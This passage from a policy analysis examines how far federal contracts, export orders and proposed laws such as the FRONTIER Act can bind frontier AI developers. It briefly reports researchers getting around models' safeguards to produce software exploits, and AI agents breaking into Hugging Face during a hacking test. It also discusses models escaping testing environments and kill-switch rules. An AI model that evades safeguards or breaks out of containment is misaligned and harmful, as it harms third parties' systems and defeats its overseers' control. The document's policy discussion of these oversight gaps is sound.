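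AI developers have not yet taken federal credit on that scale. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might backstop financing for its infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centers, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout.

Some federal credit helps developers indirectly. That same month, the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The department can set terms for Constellation, but Microsoft did not sign the loan. To influence how Microsoft trains or tests its models, the department would have to require Constellation to pass a condition on to Microsoft, much as contractors pass federal terms on to their suppliers.

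## Developers that decline federal business and other gaps

Federal conditions bind a developer only if it agrees to them, either with an agency or with a company that sells to agencies. A developer that values its freedom more than the business can refuse, and the government ordinarily buys from someone else. Even a developer that accepts the terms has usually made promises about one product for a few years, which leaves much of its work outside the agreement.

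### Who accepts the terms

A safety condition could attract developers that are already careful and lose the ones that most need to change. This resembles what economists call adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people the offerer least wants. For example, people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

Suppose three developers would each lose $100 million a year by refusing a condition on safety testing. A careful developer already runs most of the tests and can comply for $10 million. An average one would have to spend $60 million on staff and equipment. A reckless one would have to delay every product, at a cost of $400 million. The careful and average developers sign, and the reckless one gives up its federal sales. The condition has improved testing at the average developer, but it has hardly changed the careful one and does not bind the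 reckless one, which should worry the government most. If the government tightened the condition until compliance cost the average developer $120 million, that developer would refuse too.

These figures are invented, but something similar seems to happen in biology, where suppliers that sell DNA only to private laboratories have little reason to pay for screening. No leading AI developer is known to have given up federal work to avoid a safety requirement. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a demanding one, because the civilian terms mostly require documents and careful handling of government data.

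The "any lawful use" term favors developers with few restrictions of their own. Anthropic refused it in order to keep two restrictions. Tillipman reports that Altman expected a rival, probably xAI, to accept whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the Pentagon insists on this term, it may therefore end up buying from the developers with the fewest safeguards.

Adverse selection is a serious problem only if the least careful developers are also the ones that can most easily do without the government, and they may not be. xAI's owner, SpaceX, depends heavily on federal agencies, so xAI would probably find it harder than Anthropic would to refuse a safety condition, even one it strongly disliked.

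### What existing powers can do

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI surveyed the executive branch's existing powers over frontier AI. It asked whether they could support a full system of "AI Oversight", in which the government would track and license both AI chips and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' release. It concluded that such a system would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers could supply parts of it.

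Funding conditions were among the five powers the institute found most promising. It suggested adding a clause to the FAR that would set rules for developing AI safely and forbid contractors from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until it had passed a review. The FAR already used similar clauses to make suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. Other conditions could require contractors to report every purchase of advanced chips or follow specified practices while training a model. The institute was less sure that a president could impose such conditions on grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to spending.

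The institute conceded that a developer could escape the rules "by simply forgoing federal funding". It still thought a partial licensing system would be a useful part of a larger one. It proposed narrowing the gap by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that broke the rules. Doing this without Congress would now be risky, because a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that Hegseth had exceeded his authority when he banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

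The survey called it "reasonably likely" that officials would use funding conditions for oversight in some way. The contract terms that followed have dealt mainly with political neutrality, government data and military use, and none is known to require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The institute had ranked export controls higher. It noted that officials could in theory use them to license the release of models as well as the sale of chips, and two years later officials did something close to that.

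### An order that did not need consent

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs an export license for particular transactions. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies because the letters take effect without a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos or Fable models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day.

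The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With this method, someone could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

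Two weeks later Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote, without further detail, that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He then withdrew the controls entirely (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)), and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The controls did not legally depend on whether Anthropic sold anything to the government, so Lutnick could have imposed them on a developer that had never bid for a federal contract.

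The department's legal position was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, also indicate that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

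The order was also crude. It dealt with foreigners' access to two finished models, so a developer with good identity checks could have kept its American customers without fixing anything. A contract, by contrast, can specify which tests a developer must run and how it must protect its weights. The government got Anthropic to promise cooperation on such matters only by first taking two products off the market, which it can't do routinely without damaging the industry it wants to promote.

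### Private sales and separate federal versions

A startup could raise $5 billion, train a frontier model and sell it only to banks and drug companies. OMB's memoranda, GSA's clause and the Pentagon's planned security rules wouldn't affect the startup, because it would sell nothing to an agency. If its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, no federal contract would give anyone the right to test the model or demand a fix.

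A developer that does sell to agencies can avoid much of a condition's effect by making a separate federal version, usually the same model with different instructions and filters.

Whether a developer should make a separate federal version depends on the cost of applying the federal rule to every customer. Suppose a rule makes a model less useful to private customers, and a developer with $80 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.1% of its sales, or $80 million a year, by applying it to all of them. If a separate federal version costs $5 million a year to maintain, the developer will make one. Under Section 508, by contrast, vendors found a single accessible product cheaper. AI developers would probably also keep a single version if private customers liked the condition, such as better protection against hackers, but not if they disliked it.

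The administration's policies may also encourage separate versions. Tillipman observes that the administration increasingly governs public-sector and commercial AI "in opposite directions", with detailed terms for the models that agencies buy and few rules for the rest. A developer that wants to satisfy both the Pentagon and private customers may have to offer them different safeguards.

A developer would find it harder to meet conditions on how it works by making a separate version of its model for the government. The government and commercial versions come from the same base weights, so a thief who stole the commercial version would have most of what the government paid to protect. An agency that wants to influence the commercial product would therefore do better to set conditions on security and on tests of the base model than on the answers federal employees receive.

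### Models that no customer has bought

Developers use their most capable models inside the company before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. A developer might use an unreleased model for six months to write code and run experiments on its next model. A fault in the unreleased model could spread into the company's other systems, and an employee could misuse it. An agency's right to test what it buys would not help, because it has not bought that model.

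Risks can also arise while a developer is training or testing a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI was already a federal supplier, but the civilian terms did not govern how it contained models during its own tests. They covered the models it delivered to agencies and some of the supporting documents.

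An agency could write a broader clause covering a contractor's training and internal use of its models. The legal objection to regulating a company's private business would be strongest against such a clause, and the agency would have trouble detecting violations. It can observe how a model behaves on government computers, but it would need inspectors or a whistleblower to learn what the developer was doing with an unannounced model.

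### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Users can retrain the model to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse, and nobody else can switch off their copy. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release capable open-weight models.

The federal government can stop its own staff and contractors from using Chinese models, and GSA's clause restricts many of these models, with an exception for fully open ones. But DeepSeek does not sell to American agencies, so it has no federal sales to lose by ignoring their terms. An American company could also take a Chinese model, remove its refusals and sell the result to private customers without dealing with the government.

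Export controls have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI explains that they generally don't cover software released to the public without restrictions. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, also left out openly published weights. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this gave other countries an "escape hatch" and a reason to adopt open models, many of them Chinese.

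If the government instead tried to stop an American developer from publishing weights, it would have to defend the order under the First Amendment. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that restricted the publication of encryption software, though model weights may get weaker protection than other code. The government also can't use a contract or an export order to recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

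### Terms that expire

A developer's duties under a federal contract usually end when the contract does, although the model may remain in use for years. If an agency did not renew a contract that required a filter against malicious code, the developer could remove the filter the day after the contract expired. Some duties last longer, such as deleting the agency's data, but those protect the agency rather than the public.

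Presidents can also remove conditions before they have any effect. Biden's terms for leasing federal land to data centers were removed before anyone built on the land, and his last memorandum on buying AI applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks. A developer that dislikes a condition may wait for the next election, particularly if complying would be expensive.

Tillipman is more optimistic about durability, arguing that federal risk frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them". FedRAMP, the cloud security program, has survived under presidents of both parties. But cloud security was never a partisan issue, and Congress eventually wrote the program into law. AI policy has so far changed sharply with each new president, so it seems unlikely to have the same continuity unless Congress acts.

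Powers that don't depend on a developer's consent can lapse too. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, four months after Biden officials issued it. Just Security notes that Trump officials called such controls burdensome at the time, but imposed a much more sweeping restriction on a single company a year later.

### Reaching developers through other companies

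Flowdown clauses can cover a developer that sells to the government only through integrators. They don't cover developers that no federal contractor uses, and they normally apply only to the model in the federal product. GSA's version also excludes suppliers that handle no government data.

Contract terms for cloud companies could influence developers more than any other kind of contract term. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the government and also rent developers the computers they use to train and run models. Suppose GSA bought cloud services only from companies that required their largest AI customers to accept government testing and strict security. A developer with no federal sales would have to comply or find other computers. The condition could also cover training runs and internal models, since they would use the same machines.

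The cloud companies would resist. Anthropic alone has committed to pay them hundreds of billions of dollars, and they might rather lose some federal sales than drive away customers of that size. Developers could also build their own data centers, as xAI has done in Memphis, or rent computers abroad. If a president imposed such a rule without Congress, it would face the same legal objection as the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic, because much of the computing would have nothing to do with government work.

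The government can also regulate cloud companies directly. In January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department proposed making them report foreign customers that might be training models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency powers over foreign commerce, which apply whether or not a cloud company sells to federal agencies. Those powers would be much harder to use for an American developer renting computers in the United States.

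Private customers could close part of the gap by asking developers for federal standing. If banks and drug companies insisted on it, the hypothetical startup that sold only to them would have to take part in government testing. Developers would also have less reason to make separate versions for government and private customers if private customers wanted the model the government had tested. But a bank may not put much weight on a credential from a secret testing framework. Customer demand also wouldn't affect models that developers use only internally, and people who download free models seldom ask for credentials.

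### Laws that bind every developer

A statute can apply to a company that has never sold anything to the government. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would cover any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides these companies into tiers:

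| Tier | Threshold over the previous 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | None beyond the 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework covering weight security and internal use; have an annual independent audit |
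| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organization for continuing assessment |

Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The duties would also apply to its commercial models, so it couldn't avoid them by making a separate federal version.

The bill would also cover some accidents during training and testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online forum post, points out that a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody had been hurt. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, with a report due within 72 hours. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*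 (Kelley, 2026).

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process, and could no longer use a secret export letter to do so. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections, including judicial review and possibly a congressional override, because it fears that a president could otherwise use control over releases to reward allies and punish critics.

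The thresholds also leave gaps. A company that spent billions of dollars on research but kept its models to itself could have almost no revenue and fall below the "large" tier. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, although it would still have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders. Better training methods will also let developers build more capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The summary mentions a power for the official in charge to raise the thresholds by rule, but no power to lower them.

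Open-weight models would remain difficult to control. An American developer would have duties before it published the weights, but an emergency order could not retrieve them afterwards. The bill's wording might cover a Chinese developer, but American officials would struggle to audit or fine a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It has the same weakness, because a developer cannot shut down a copy of its model running on someone else's computer.

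The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the ways of extending contract conditions.

| Gap | Flowdown | Conditions on cloud companies | Federal standing as a credential | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal sales | Closes it only where a customer sells to agencies | Closes it for developers that rent computers | Closes it where private customers ask | Closes it above the thresholds |
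| Separate federal version | Leaves it | Closes it if the terms cover every model | Narrows it | Closes it |
| Internal models | Leaves it | Closes it for rented computers | Leaves it | Narrows it, mainly for large developers |
| Training and testing | Leaves it | Closes it for rented computers | Leaves it | Narrows it |
| Open-weight models | Leaves it | Covers only copies on those clouds | Leaves it | Covers American developers before release |
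| Terms that expire | Leaves it | Leaves it | Narrows it if demand continues | Closes it unless Congress changes the law |

Some developers would welcome a safety law. OpenAI has lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). A developer that already tests its models carefully has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would impose the same costs on less careful rivals, whereas a contract condition would not.

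Such a bill may be hard to pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

A federal law could also remove rules that already bind developers whether or not they agree to them. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-safety statutes, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, and its federal testing program would be voluntary, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress overrode state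 laws and set weak federal duties, more would depend on contracts than before.

### How many developers would refuse

For now, few leading American developers seem inclined to give up federal work. Tillipman points out that the major ones already supply the federal government and all want more of its business. Even after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic went to court to protect its right to compete for contracts and kept offering discounts to civilian agencies. A developer's theoretical ability to refuse matters less if every company that can train a frontier model wants to sell to the government.

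This largely answers the worry about companies with no federal sales, but it does little to address the other gaps, because a willing supplier can still make a separate federal version, use untested models internally or run a dangerous experiment before it has anything to sell. It also describes how developers behave under conditions that place little burden on them. A requirement to delay every release by a month would be a much harder test of their interest in federal business.

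Private sales may keep growing faster than federal ones, which would make the government a less important customer and refusal more common. Cheaper training would also make refusal more common by letting more companies build frontier models, including some that have never wanted government work and some based abroad. If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, a group planning an attack would not need a model from a company that sells to agencies.

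The government can also widen the gap by excluding a developer from federal business. If the Pentagon keeps Anthropic out of its supply chain, the security standards that section 1513 requires for suppliers' model weights may never apply to Anthropic, even though the NSA reportedly found one of the company's models useful enough to deploy.
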